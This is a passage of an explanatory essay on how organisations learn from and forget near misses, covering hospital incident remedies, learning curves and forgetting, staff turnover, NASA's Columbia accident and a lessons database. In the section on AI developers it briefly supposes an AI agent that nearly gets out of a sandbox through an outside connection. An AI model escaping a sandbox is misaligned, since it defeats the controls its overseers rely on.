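Other studies also find few strong recommendations. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* examines 1,006 recommendations from 300 investigations and rates 6% of the classifications strong, 51% medium and 43% weak. One in five investigations contained at least one strong recommendation. *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* cites a review of 4,579 recommendations in which fewer than 7% were strong.

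Better investigations do not always produce stronger remedies. England's National Health Service has been replacing root cause analysis with a method that examines how tasks, equipment, staff and organisation interact. In *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) compared seven reports from before the change with seven from after it, all at one mental health trust. The average quality score rose from 1.09 to 1.73 out of 2, but the share of remedies in the weakest category, which includes training and new or revised policies, was 82% before and 89% after.

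The rise from 82% to 89% means little, because there were so few reports and the later cases included more deaths, but there is no sign of improvement. The percentages are also hard to compare between studies, because revising a policy counts as medium strength on some scales and weak on others. Even so, the studies consistently find that strong remedies are rare.

One reason may be that the teams lack the authority or knowledge to do more. At the hospital that Kellogg and colleagues studied, a typical team had six to eight members and met once or twice. Such a team can quickly arrange a training session, but it can't redesign a vial or rebuild a ward. *Our first review*, an evaluation of public hospitals in Hong Kong, attributes weak recommendations to teams' lack of training and expertise in human factors (how the design of work affects people's performance) and to the difficulty of making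 large changes across the organisation.

The name "root cause analysis" may also mislead. Peerally et al. (2016) object that it implies an accident has only one cause, or a few. They criticise techniques such as the "five whys", in which the team asks why something happened, then why *that* happened, and so on. In the case of the wrong vial, one chain of questions leads to a purchasing decision that made the two products look alike, and another leads to a staffing decision that left the nurse with too many patients. A team that follows only one chain can feel that it has finished without having looked at the other.

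The ranking is mostly based on engineering judgement. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that the same events kept recurring because the remedies were weak, but they had no comparison group of hospitals with strong remedies. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so 25 forgotten objects in eight years is roughly one in 11,000 operations. A better remedy might have prevented many of them, but these data cannot show how many. The ranking is still a sensible default, since removing a drug makes it impossible for a nurse to inject it by mistake.

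### Changing the method or changing the aim

How strong a remedy is doesn't determine how deeply an organisation has learned. Single-loop learning keeps an organisation's aims, while double-loop learning changes them, including the standards it uses to judge its performance. Argyris and Schön borrow the distinction from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby and illustrate it in a footnote with a thermostat. Opening and closing a valve to keep a room at the set temperature is like single-loop learning, and changing the setting is like double-loop learning.

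Suppose the hospital with the wrong vial keeps the concentrate on its wards so that nurses can start any infusion within ten minutes. After the near miss, the pharmacy replaces it with ready-diluted bags. This is a strong remedy because it removes the hazard. It is still single-loop learning, because the hospital has kept its ten-minute goal and found a safer way to meet it.

Now suppose the diluted drug does not keep, so the pharmacy has to prepare each bag when a doctor orders it, which takes an hour. The hospital can no longer have both the speed and the safety it wants. Staff check who needs the drug at once and find that hardly anyone outside intensive care does. The hospital decides other patients can wait and stops treating an hour's delay as bad service. This is double-loop learning, because the hospital has changed what it counts as doing well.

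The organisation could make the same decision without any learning in Argyris and Schön's sense. If the chief pharmacist uses rank to order the concentrate off the wards, the conflict ends, but neither side understands it any better. Patients are safer, at least for now, but a ward manager who still believes that every infusion is urgent may start keeping a few vials in a drawer.

Double-loop learning is not always better. Argyris and Schön say that people have to judge the new values on their merits. A hospital that inquires into a conflict between safety and cost could just as well decide to care less about safety. But double-loop learning is necessary when a near miss results from the organisation doing what it set out to do. Reading labels more carefully will not resolve a conflict between two of the hospital's own aims. The Navy's adoption of the Sidewinder involved some double-loop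 learning, since it meant accepting a missile that did not work through cloud.

### Changes that do not improve safety

An organisation can also change its practice permanently and be no safer. Levitt and March describe superstitious learning, in which people mistakenly link an action to a result. This is a particular risk after near misses because serious events are rare. Argyris and Schön give the example of managers who credit a new policy with a rise in profits that came from a better market. They mention March's suggestion that managers like such conclusions because they support the belief that managers are in control.

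The 25 forgotten objects show how easily this could happen. If such events occur at random, at an average rate of 25 in eight years, the probability of having none in the next t years is

e^(−3.125t)

The chance of going without another case is about 46% for three months and 21% for six. A hospital that responded to each case with an ineffective reminder would therefore still go three months without another case nearly half the time, and somebody would probably conclude that the reminder had worked.

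The Joint Commission's *Guidelines for development of strong corrective actions* call for a measurement for every action. A process measure confirms that staff have carried out the action, and an outcome measure shows whether it helped. Outcomes are difficult to measure for rare events because a hospital might wait years for enough cases. It can learn sooner by counting something more frequent, such as how often the sponge count is wrong before the surgeon closes the wound, provided that staff record every occasion. Even a correct lesson may later become a "competence trap", when conditions change but people keep using a method that used to succeed.

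Years of unanswered suggestions can make an organisation worse without anyone deciding on the change. A nurse told Tucker and Edmondson that colleagues on her floor used to propose changes, but "no one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying." Tucker and Edmondson think constant workarounds have a similar effect because they wear nurses out, leaving them less energy for anything beyond the immediate task.

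Argyris and Schön point out that one inquiry can produce learning in one part of an organisation and deterioration in another. A second check on dangerous drugs is a plausible case. Suppose a nurse working alone misses 1 in 20 wrong vials, and the hospital then requires a second nurse to check. If both are as careful as before and their mistakes are independent, they will miss only 1 in 400. But if each relies on the other and misses 1 in 5, together they will miss 1 in 25, which is only slightly better than one nurse alone and takes twice the work.

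Such rules accumulate because each takes little effort to write and investigators are seldom asked to remove one. At the mental health trust, the seven earlier investigations produced 57 remedies (about 8 each), and the seven later ones produced 135 (about 19 each). Roughly half of the later remedies were to tell staff to follow a policy, update a policy, or check that staff were complying with one. If staff ignore a new rule, only the espoused theory has changed. If they obey it, they may have less time to watch patients on a busy ward.

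### When a quick fix is the right response

Tucker and Edmondson agree that workers have to solve the immediate problem before they can carry on. A nurse whose patient needs clean sheets tonight has to find some. The operators at Davis-Besse were likewise right to close the second valve immediately. The manufacturer was at fault for not passing on the lesson afterwards.

Inquiry also takes time. If a nurse spent ten minutes reporting each of her five or six problems, she would lose most of an hour every shift, which is more time than she spends on workarounds. Many problems will also never recur. Tucker and Edmondson estimate that workarounds waste $256,000 a year in nursing time at a 200-bed hospital, and they argue that removing the causes could pay for itself. Their argument is plausible but incomplete, because they do not estimate the cost of doing so.

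Strong remedies have drawbacks. A hospital that bans the concentrate from every ward may delay treatment for the rare patient who needs it within minutes, and a new building is much harder to undo than a reminder. For some hazards, there is also little to redesign. Challinor and colleagues note that engineered controls suit stable hazards and standard procedures, whereas mental health care depends on staff judging the state of a particular patient. Some engineered controls are still possible in mental health care, such as an alarm on the top of a door that a patient might use for hanging.

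These are good reasons not to investigate everything, but they do not justify saying nothing. In one of Tucker and Edmondson's few examples of second-order problem solving, an inexperienced nurse from intensive care had delivered a sleeping child to the cancer ward and left behind a specialised bed that her own unit needed. The ward nurse sent the bed back and also telephoned the intensive care manager. In a call that probably took a minute or two, she explained that she didn't want to get anyone into trouble and asked the manager to talk to the intensive care nurse so that it would not happen again.

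A tally sheet by the linen cupboard would take even less time, and a manager could look into the problems that appear on it most often. But a problem that could kill someone, such as a wrong vial, should prompt an inquiry the first time it happens. The nurse's job is to fix the problem and mention it. Tucker and Edmondson call the employee who does this a "noisy complainer" and consider her more valuable than the colleague who copes with everything and never bothers the manager.

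## Knowledge that leaves with the people who hold it

A change in practice prompted by a near miss can later disappear because its *carriers*, the few people who understood the reason for it, have left.

Suppose the chemical plant with the re-piped valves had never bought the hose couplings. Instead, a shift supervisor taught her crews to feel each pipe before opening its valve, and she told every newcomer about the Monday when a pipe that should have been cold was hot. The mix-ups stopped. Two years later she took a job at another company. Her successor had never heard the story and saw no harm in letting operators skip the check when they were busy, and within a year nobody was doing it.

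For those two years the plant looked like one that had learned. An investigator who compared the operators' habits before and after the near miss would have found a real improvement. The investigator would have discovered how fragile it was only by asking who kept the habit going, or by returning while the supervisor was on a long holiday.

*What Is An Organization That It May Learn?* says that small professional organisations, such as research and development firms, design offices and software companies, often lose knowledge because people come and go and take their ideas with them. Some of these firms notice the risk and try to document what people know before they leave. Larger organisations can be vulnerable too, if only one person understands how the budget works.

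### What a carrier knows

The supervisor knew facts, such as which pipes the contractors had moved. She also knew the reason for the rule about touching pipes, and she had the skill to apply it because she could tell a dangerously hot pipe from one that had only been in the sun. When she leaves, the plant may keep one of these kinds of knowledge and lose the others.

Facts are the easiest kind of knowledge to keep when people leave. An organisation can record them in a corrected pipe drawing, or in a lessons-learned database if people read it.

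A plant can manage for some time after the reasons for its routines are forgotten, since newcomers can follow a routine without knowing its history. But a manager who wants to save time and doesn't know why operators touch the pipes will reasonably propose that they stop. If the plant later fits couplings that make a wrong connection impossible, touching the pipes becomes pointless, but a crew that doesn't know the reason for the rule may carry on for years.

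Skill is the hardest kind of knowledge to write down. Argyris and Schön describe research by Sylvia Scribner and her colleagues on veteran milkmen, who worked out complicated orders far faster than their school-trained co-workers. The milkmen used visual patterns they saw in the standard milk containers, so a manual that listed the arithmetic would have left out their method.

People can also lose a skill without leaving. Reviewing earlier research, David and Brachet (2011) report in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* that skills fade most in tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, such as following a protocol. This is a problem for emergency procedures, which staff must carry out in the right order but rarely use.

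### Measuring how fast organisations forget

Economists and management researchers usually measure forgetting through productivity. The airframe learning curve assumes that a factory keeps all its experience for ever, so a plane built ten years ago counts as much as one built last month. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, dropped that assumption. Their model lets experience shrink by a constant fraction each month:

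E_t = δ × E_(t−1) + q_(t−1)

Here E_t is the stock of experience at the start of month t, q_(t−1) is the previous month's output, and δ is the share of old experience that survives each month. If δ is 1, no experience is lost and the model reduces to the ordinary learning curve. Researchers estimate δ by finding the value that best fits the labour hours each product took.

Small differences in δ matter a great deal. If δ is 0.75 and production stops, the share of experience left after a year is

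0.75¹² ≈ 0.03

or about 3%. Even a factory that never stops cannot build up experience indefinitely. With steady output of q a month, its stock levels off at q / (1 − δ), because at that point each month's new experience only replaces what has faded. For δ = 0.75 the ceiling is four months' worth of output, however long the factory has been running. For δ = 0.96 it is 25 months' worth.

Argote and colleagues applied the model to American shipyards of the Second World War and found that knowledge gained through production faded rapidly. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995) came to the same conclusion in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, which followed 36 Pennsylvania pizza shops, owned by 10 franchisees, for a year and a half. The cost of each pizza fell as a shop gained experience, but what the shop had learned faded rapidly.

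The most detailed case is the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, an airliner built between 1970 and 1984. For *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard obtained the labour hours for almost all 250 planes. At first, the hours per plane fell along the standard learning curve, and the 112th plane took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose, peaking again in March 1980, nearly 70 planes later.

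Benkard's explanation is that Lockheed lost some of what it had learned from building earlier planes. Its output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year because airlines' orders were erratic. Aircraft makers laid workers off when orders fell and often could not rehire them when orders recovered. Benkard estimated δ, the share of experience retained from one month to the next, at 0.96, so about 61% of the experience at the start of a year survived to the end of it. By the same estimates, a factory that built nothing for a year would need roughly 36% more labour for its next plane.

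Benkard checked several other explanations for the rise in labour hours. A strike in late 1977 came when the factory was already building very few planes, and it could not explain a peak more than two years later. A new version of the plane with a shorter fuselage explained part of the rise, because only about 70% of the experience with one version carried over to the other. The first plane of the new type took about 25% more labour than an old one would have. But hours for the older version had been rising as well.

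The shipyard result has held up less well. The yards built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, and researchers had long treated them as a classic example of learning by doing. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used historical records that earlier researchers had not. At Calship, one of the largest yards, output per worker rose impressively, but equipment per worker also rose and ship quality fell. Thompson measured quality by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten its crew's lives.

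*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used better data from the National Archives, which allowed for changes in what the shipyards were building. It found much lower rates of forgetting than earlier estimates, possibly zero. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post that quotes the writer Hidalgo, gives the new estimate as 3–6% a month and the old one as 15–25%.

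| Study | Product | Share kept each month | Share left after a year without production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argote and colleagues | Liberty ships | 0.75 to 0.85 | 3% to 14% |
| Thompson | Liberty ships | 0.94 to 0.97, possibly 1 | 48% to 69%, possibly all |
| Benkard | L-1011 airliners | 0.96 | 61% |

The 3% figure is therefore probably much too low, even for the shipyards. Benkard's estimate is more precise and fits the data closely, but it comes from one aircraft at one company. Benkard also doubts that forgetting matters in every industry. The industries where researchers had found it by then all relied heavily on labour, had fairly high staff turnover and seemed to depend on what individual workers learned.

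The studies behind these rates measure how efficiently people do work that they repeat all the time, so the rates don't show how fast organisations forget near misses. Efficiency is different from safety, and Calship learned a great deal by the usual measure while its ships became more likely to crack. A near miss is also a single event, and its lesson may be a simple rule that people either follow or don't. Such a rule could last much longer than skill at riveting if it is written on the equipment, or people could stop following it as soon as the one supervisor who enforced it leaves.

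Research on quality is a little closer to the case of near misses, because quality improvement projects are also deliberate attempts to put something right. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* examined 2,732 such projects at 295 suppliers of a car manufacturer and found that forgetting affected the gains from them. So deliberate improvements can be vulnerable to forgetting too. However, a plant may not notice that it has lost a safety habit until it has an accident, whereas a supplier whose parts get worse will presumably hear about it from its customer.

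### Is staff turnover the cause?

An organisation's experience can fade because experienced people leave, because those who stay get out of practice, or because the work changes and makes old experience less useful. Benkard's data cannot separate the effect of departures from that of individual forgetting. Both are plausible at Lockheed, where a worker could spend up to four weeks on one assembly and so might go a long time without repeating a task.

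Lockheed's union contract also made each departure more disruptive. Senior workers could claim better jobs that became vacant, and during lay-offs they could displace junior colleagues. One vacancy could set off up to ten moves. A company can therefore lose experience even when hardly anybody leaves, because people move out of jobs they know well.

López and Suñé, in *Turnover-induced Forgetting*, review several studies that looked for an effect of turnover and did not find one. Argote and colleagues concluded that hiring and firing made no significant difference to productivity in the shipyards. Darr and colleagues could not confirm an effect in the pizza study, although they still suspected one. López and Suñé thought the data might be too coarse, since figures that cover long periods can hide a drop in productivity that lasts a few weeks.

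López and Suñé therefore recorded who worked each shift on one production line for about a year. The workers cut salted cod with a fast mechanical saw, which takes little technical knowledge but a lot of practice, and beginners worked slowly for fear of injury. For most of the first part of the year, about three permanent employees did the cutting. In the busy season the company added more workers, many of them temporary, bringing the total to between six and ten. López and Suñé report that productivity fell because the newcomers lowered the average level of experience on the line.

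Suppose three veterans have each worked 100 shifts and five beginners join them. Average experience drops from 100 shifts to 37.5, although nobody has left or forgotten anything. López and Suñé count this as organisational forgetting. By the same measure, the company "learns" when it dismisses the beginners, so the measure tracks the average skill of whoever is on shift, not what the company has stored. Dilution still matters for safety, because a lesson that three people know may not reach the other five before the next rush.

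David and Brachet have the best evidence on departures because they could link performance to individual paramedics, using records of ambulance calls for injured patients in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005. This let them estimate separately how much experience a company retained from paramedics who stayed and from those who left. They found that turnover and fading skills both did damage, and that turnover did about twice as much.

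As an invented example, suppose a paramedic's past experience is worth 100. If she stays, 94 of it is still useful to the company after some time, and 6 has been lost to fading skill. If she leaves, her colleagues and the company's procedures preserve only 82. Her departure therefore means a further loss of 12, twice the loss from fading skill, before the company has trained a replacement.

The conflict with the shipyard studies may partly reflect a real difference between the two kinds of work. A paramedic works with little supervision and judges each patient on the spot, so much of what she knows probably never gets into a procedure. A shipyard may keep more of its knowledge in drawings, tools and the layout of the yard. David and Brachet also expect turnover to do more harm where a firm fails to record its experience, and less where new technology is making old experience obsolete.

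None of these studies measures the effect of losing a particular person who holds a safety lesson, and an average turnover rate is a poor guide to it. A plant could replace forty new recruits in a year without losing any safety lessons, then lose an important one when a supervisor retires.

### Do organisations have memories?

Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer and safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, thought that organisations in general forget their accidents. His 1993 book *Lessons from Disaster* is subtitled *How Organizations Have No Memory and Accidents Recur*. In his view, only people remember accidents, and when they move on after some years, the company has the same accident again. He advised engineers never to remove equipment or abandon a procedure until they know why it was introduced.

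Kletz's claim that organisations have no memory is too strong if taken literally, but more convincing if he means that they keep none *by default*. A hose coupling will go on preventing mix-ups after everyone who remembers the hot pipe has retired. Kletz also wanted companies to write the reasons for their rules into the rules themselves, which would be pointless if organisations could not store anything.

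In *Towards an Improved Understanding of Organisational Learning*, a doctoral thesis in engineering, Beale (2018) argues that individuals do much of their learning involuntarily, while organisations do so very little or not at all. An operator who burns her hand on a pipe will be wary of it the next day whether or not she decides to be, but her plant will do nothing differently unless somebody draws, welds, writes or teaches something.

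Repeated accidents are weaker evidence than they seem for Kletz's view that organisations forget, because a company may never have learned the lesson in the first place. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, had never received Dunn's advice. To show that an organisation forgot, an investigator needs evidence that its practice changed after the earlier event and later changed back.

When someone who knows a lesson changes employer, the new employer may gain what the old one loses. If one of the United pilots who heard about the near miss outside Dulles had moved to TWA that autumn, he might have warned his new colleagues about the approach. If the person leaving has already taught a few colleagues, the old employer keeps the lesson too.

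How well this works depends on what the person who moves knows. What the supervisor knows about her old plant's pipes is useless at her new one. Her skill may transfer only in part. Benkard found that only 70% of experience carried over between two versions of the same airliner, even though largely the same workers built both in the same factories, and he regarded this as the most one could expect between different aircraft. The reason for her rule is that people who choose valves by position will open the wrong one when somebody moves the pipes, and knowing that would be useful in almost any chemical plant.

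She would still have to persuade her new employer to act on her insight. She has no standing there when she arrives, and her new colleagues have not been frightened by a near miss of their own. She may also have signed an agreement not to discuss her former employer's affairs, and incidents are among the things companies most want to keep private.

### Staff who move between AI developers

AI developers are much bigger than the small firms that Argyris and Schön had in mind, but their staff also often change employers. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way.

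Safety staff have moved too. Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control very capable AI, joined Anthropic in 2024. In January 2026 The Verge reported that Andrea Vallone, who had led safety research at OpenAI, had joined Leike's team. The following month OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead its preparations for severe risks. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned that same month.

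SignalFire counted people and the news reports recorded who went where, so none of this shows that a developer has lost a lesson. Nobody seems to have published a study that follows a safety practice at an AI developer before and after the people who understood it left. The closest research is on government software. According to *Organizational Memory Loss*, a 2025 study of federal IT projects at 94 American agencies found that employee turnover significantly disrupted the projects' outcomes. But those projects are very different from training AI models, and a project can run late or over budget without anyone forgetting a near miss.

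Simple arithmetic gives some idea of the exposure. Suppose that a lesson is known only to one recent recruit, who leaves within two years with a probability of 20% at one company and 33% at another. If three such recruits know it and they decide independently, the chance that all three leave falls to

- 0.20³ ≈ 0.8% at the first company
- 0.33³ ≈ 3.6% at the second

So telling two colleagues reduces the risk far more than any realistic improvement in retention would. But people who work together often leave together, because they share a grievance or a rival hires several of them at once. If the three always stay or leave as a group, the risk is still 20% or 33%, and telling two people on the same team hasn't reduced it. It would be safer to tell someone in another department.

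Developers have some advantages over a chemical plant because much of their work is already in code, logs and automated tests. A test that runs before every release keeps running after the engineer who wrote it has left. But these records preserve a rule better than the reason for it. For example, an engineer might block a sandbox's connection to an outside server after an agent nearly gets out through it, and then move to a competitor. A year later, a colleague finds the block is slowing her experiments. If the only note in the file is "blocked", she may well remove the block.

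A developer could check for this without much effort by picking a few dozen settings that engineers added after near misses and asking the people who now maintain them what each one is for.

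## Change that lasts and change that fades

When an engineer blocks a connection after a near miss, the safeguard works even if everyone forgets the event, whereas a supervisor's lesson to her crews to feel each pipe lasts only while somebody keeps teaching it. Embedding, Argyris and Schön's fourth condition for organisational learning, means storing a lesson like hers so that it no longer depends on the few people who discovered it.

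Members of a small team can keep their picture of the work up to date by talking to each other. *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?* argues that people in a large organisation cannot rely on this and need things they can all refer to, which Argyris and Schön call maps, memories and programs. The chemical plant where contractors moved the pipes could use any of them:

| Form | What it includes | Example at the plant | How it can fail |
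| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Map | Work-flow diagrams, organisation charts, drawings, photographs | A corrected drawing of the pipes, on the wall beside the valves | Contractors move the pipes again and nobody redraws it |
| Memory | Files, records, databases | A report explaining why it went wrong to choose valves by position | Nobody reads it |
| Program | Procedures, work plans, policies, templates | A checklist telling operators to read the tag before they open a valve | Operators tick the boxes at the end of the shift |

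Argyris and Schön classify tools and other physical objects as memories. But a coupling that accepts only the right hose deserves its own category, because it works even if nobody consults it. Operators can ignore a drawing or a checklist without noticing. To bypass the coupling, somebody has to fit an adaptor or cut the coupling off, and will probably have to explain why. Lessons embedded in physical design are therefore the hardest to forget.

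Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw the same lesson for AI from the study of past disasters. They think it is better to eliminate a hazard through design than to add controls to contain it, and they say that AI research pays too little attention to this kind of design.

A coupling prevents only the mistake its designer had in mind. It won't help if a supplier fills the tanker with the wrong liquid. A maintenance engineer who finds the coupling awkward and doesn't know why it was installed may also replace it with a standard fitting, so the plant needs the report that explains it.

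### Four tests of a lasting change

Argyris and Schön do not say how long a change must survive to count as embedded. A number of years would be a poor standard anyway, since a bad quarter can finish off a habit that has lasted a decade. It is more useful to ask what the change has survived:

1. *Staff change.* People keep to it after those who introduced it have left.
2. *Pressure.* They keep to it when it costs them time or money.
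3. *Reason.* Someone who never met the discoverers can find out why it exists.
4. *Behaviour.* An observer can see people doing it, and does not have to take the manual's word for it.

A plant can check most of this without waiting years. It can watch a crew of newcomers on a night shift, or ask a maintenance engineer what the coupling is for. The effect of time pressure is easier to miss because it may barely change the average. Suppose operators feel the pipe every time in normal weeks but only half the time in rush weeks, which account for a tenth of valve openings. An auditor would find that they comply 95% of the time, even though they skip half the checks in the weeks when they are most likely to reach for the wrong valve.

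A change that has never been through a rush or a staff departure has not passed those two tests, though it may later. Even a change that passes all four tests may be based on a wrong lesson.

### NASA between *Challenger* and *Columbia*

Few organisations have had a stronger reason to change than NASA after it lost *Challenger* in 1986. On 1 February 2003 it lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, which broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing 81.9 seconds after launch.

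NASA had made real changes in between. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), NASA spent 32 months redesigning and requalifying the boosters. It also moved management of the shuttle programme from Houston to its headquarters in Washington and set up a safety office there. The lesson about the joint that had destroyed *Challenger* was built into the hardware, and it lasted. The shuttle then flew 87 missions, and that joint did not destroy another orbiter.

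*Challenger* also showed more broadly that damage the designers did not expect is a warning, even if the shuttle lands safely. That lesson applied to the foam that came off the shuttle's tank. The specifications said that the tank should shed no debris that could endanger the crew, but on the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many heat-resistant tiles that NASA had to replace more than 300. Cameras later recorded foam coming off on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Staff repaired the tiles each time and gradually came to treat foam as a maintenance matter.

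After *Challenger*, NASA began to label problems "in family" if engineers had met and analysed them before, and "out of family" if they had not. NASA intended this reform to draw more attention to unfamiliar problems, but as a result foam loss, which was very familiar, got less attention.

In October 2002 the shuttle *Atlantis* lost a block of foam measuring about 4 by 5 by 12 inches, which gouged one of the boosters. The foam came from the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near the struts that join the shuttle to the tank. NASA's photo analysts recommended classing the loss as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required someone to solve the problem, or show that it was harmless, before the next launch. NASA had classed every earlier bipod foam loss that it knew of this way. This time, managers only asked the tank project to find the cause by 5 December, although the next launch was due on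 10 November. They later let the deadline slip until after *Columbia*'s flight as well.

NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the next flight would not lose foam from the same place. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board went back over the pictures and found two losses that NASA had missed. It put the true rate at about one flight in ten. NASA was then planning ten flights in less than 16 months. The chance that at least one of them would lose bipod foam was

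- 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10% on the safety office's figure
- 1 − 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 65% on the Board's

A manager who had seen the 65% figure would have found it hard to call such losses rare. The chance of a disaster was lower than 65%, because most of these losses had done no serious harm.

The ten flights led up to the launch of Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, planned for 19 February 2004. NASA had promised the White House and Congress that it could keep the station on schedule, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Senior managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that there was no undue pressure, but many workers disagreed, and the Board sided with the workers. It concluded that the date seemed to have influenced the decision to keep flying after the *Atlantis* foam loss.

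*Staff change.* NASA judged the danger to *Columbia* in flight partly with Crater, a computer model that estimates how deeply debris will penetrate the tiles. Experienced engineers at Boeing's site in Huntington Beach, California, had always run it, but Boeing was moving the work to Houston and few of them were willing to go. In October 2002 a shuttle programme assessment predicted that the move would raise the risk to missions until the end of 2003. *Columbia*'s flight was the first on which the Houston engineers worked without guidance from California. The foam was about 400 times larger than anything Crater was meant to handle, and nobody called Huntington Beach to check whether the result was meaningful.

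NASA did not keep its reasons for accepting known risks up to date or consistent. It had a list of 4,222 shuttle components whose failure could destroy the vehicle and its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them because it could not redesign or replace the part. More than 36% of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. In 1992, one NASA office closed its file on foam lost from the bipod ramp by calling the loss an "accepted flight risk", while another closed its file on the same loss by calling it no safety issue. Ten years later, a slide used to argue that it was safe to launch after the *Atlantis* foam loss wrongly stated that the ramp's design had not changed. While *Columbia* was in orbit, the manager who chaired its mission team looked up this argument and called it "lousy" in an email.

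Carroll, who studied learning in nuclear and chemical plants, expects problems to recur in organisations whose groups each have their own partial understanding of the work. NASA, with its two files on one piece of foam, fits that description well.

The Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, Naval Reactors, did better on the same points. Its director serves at least eight years, and it records the reasoning behind every technical requirement. From 1996 it taught more than 5,000 of its people about the *Challenger* accident. NASA, by contrast, was not using any of its past accidents to train new engineers or future managers.

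### Did NASA forget, or had it never learned?

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that management decisions had, over time, undone the changes made after *Challenger*, and also that NASA had never fixed the causes of that accident. Both conclusions can be true because they apply to different changes.

Some reforms faded. As the shuttle budget lost 40% of its purchasing power over a decade, NASA handed more of the work to contractors and cut the staff who oversaw them. Other reforms were weak from the start. The *Challenger* commission wanted the new safety office to have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, but NASA left each centre's safety staff reporting to that centre's director.

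NASA had also kept some of its caution. It grounded the whole fleet in the summer of 2002 over technical problems found in maintenance, and it had stopped launches for months over faulty wiring. Its managers were willing to stop for a problem they considered dangerous, but they had classed foam as a nuisance.

NASA's "can-do" culture, which was older than either accident, survived best. According to the Board, it dated from the moon landings and outlasted changes of administrator, reorganisations and the arrival of new directors at three centres. Argyris and Schön would presumably say that this culture was NASA's theory-in-use, and that much of what NASA adopted after 1986 became part only of its espoused theory.

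The Board's account closely resembles Diane Vaughan's book on *Challenger*, but the resemblance is not independent support for her theory. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents. The dates, waivers and deadlines do not depend on her theory, though, and they are enough to show that NASA failed the four tests on its treatment of foam. The comparison with the Navy is weaker evidence. The Board chose the Navy's programmes for their good records, and a submarine reactor differs from a shuttle in so many ways that nobody can say how much of the difference in safety comes from writing reasons down.

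### A database that few people used

NASA set up a paper-based Lessons Learned Information System in 1992 and put it online two years later. The system was an organisational memory in Argyris and Schön's terms, and auditors have examined it twice.

The first audit followed the loss of two Mars spacecraft, which had raised the suspicion that projects were not using lessons from earlier ones. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, surveyed all of NASA's programme and project managers for its report *NASA* (2002). The system held over 900 lessons by then. NASA kept each entry indefinitely and never checked whether it was still relevant, and one respondent complained about having to dig through irrelevant lessons to reach the few "jewels". NASA required its managers to contribute, but only 23% had ever entered a lesson, according to Government Executive's *NASA managers not sharing lessons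 learned, report says* (2002). Managers said they were short of time, and some feared that a lesson about a failure would make them look bad at their jobs.

Ten years later, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) surveyed the managers of 28 recent missions. Sixteen had used the system and 12 had contributed to it. Both shares are higher than the earlier 23%, but the two surveys covered very different groups. NASA had also weakened its rules. Those from 2002 and 2005 had told managers to submit lessons throughout a project. From 2007 managers had to do so only at the end, when people have moved on or forgotten the details, and the rules no longer explicitly required them to use the system. Four of NASA's ten centres lacked the committee that was supposed to run the process.

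A lack of money does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Over three years, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California received $70,000 for this work and contributed 35 lessons, or $2,000 a lesson. The Glenn Research Center in Ohio received about $470,000 and contributed five, or $94,000 a lesson. Some of Glenn's money paid for sharing knowledge across the whole agency, so the true gap is smaller. The inspectors judged the system of "diminishing and questionable value". NASA's chief engineer replied that it was one tool among several and worth the cost.

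The chief engineer had a point, because low use of a database does not prove that nobody learned. Managers told GAO that they learned lessons mainly from project reviews and conversations with colleagues. But lessons passed between colleagues depend on the people who know them, and NASA was losing experienced people at the time.

The most telling finding in the second audit may be that six of the ten centres did not cross-reference their lessons to their engineering and management standards. An engineer designing a fuel valve will open the standard for fuel valves because the job requires it. She is much less likely to search a database for accidents she does not know happened. If the standard cites the accident behind each requirement, she sees the lesson and the reason for it when she needs them.

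### What accident statistics add

One agency's history cannot show how common this pattern is. Several researchers have tested across whole industries whether organisations have fewer failures after bad events than before them.

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai used the worldwide record of orbital launch attempts to relate the chance that a launch would fail to the number of the organisation's previous successes and failures. Earlier failures improved later performance more than earlier successes did. What organisations learned from failure also faded more slowly than what they learned from success.

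For airlines, the kind of accident matters as well as the number. In *Learning from Complexity* (2002), Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan examined accidents and incidents at American carriers from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose earlier accidents and incidents had varied causes went on to have lower accident rates than those where the causes were similar. Haunschild and Sullivan argue that people tend to settle for a simple answer, such as blaming the pilot, when events are alike, but search harder when the causes vary. The benefit appeared mainly at specialist airlines, which had a narrower range of operations.

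Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley's 2016 study of near misses at American airlines used a regression model for counts of rare events that compares each airline with itself over time, so that an airline that has always been careful does not distort the result. The study found that near misses led to improvement only when the danger was obvious. An airline that responds only to obvious danger will therefore miss many chances to learn before an accident happens.

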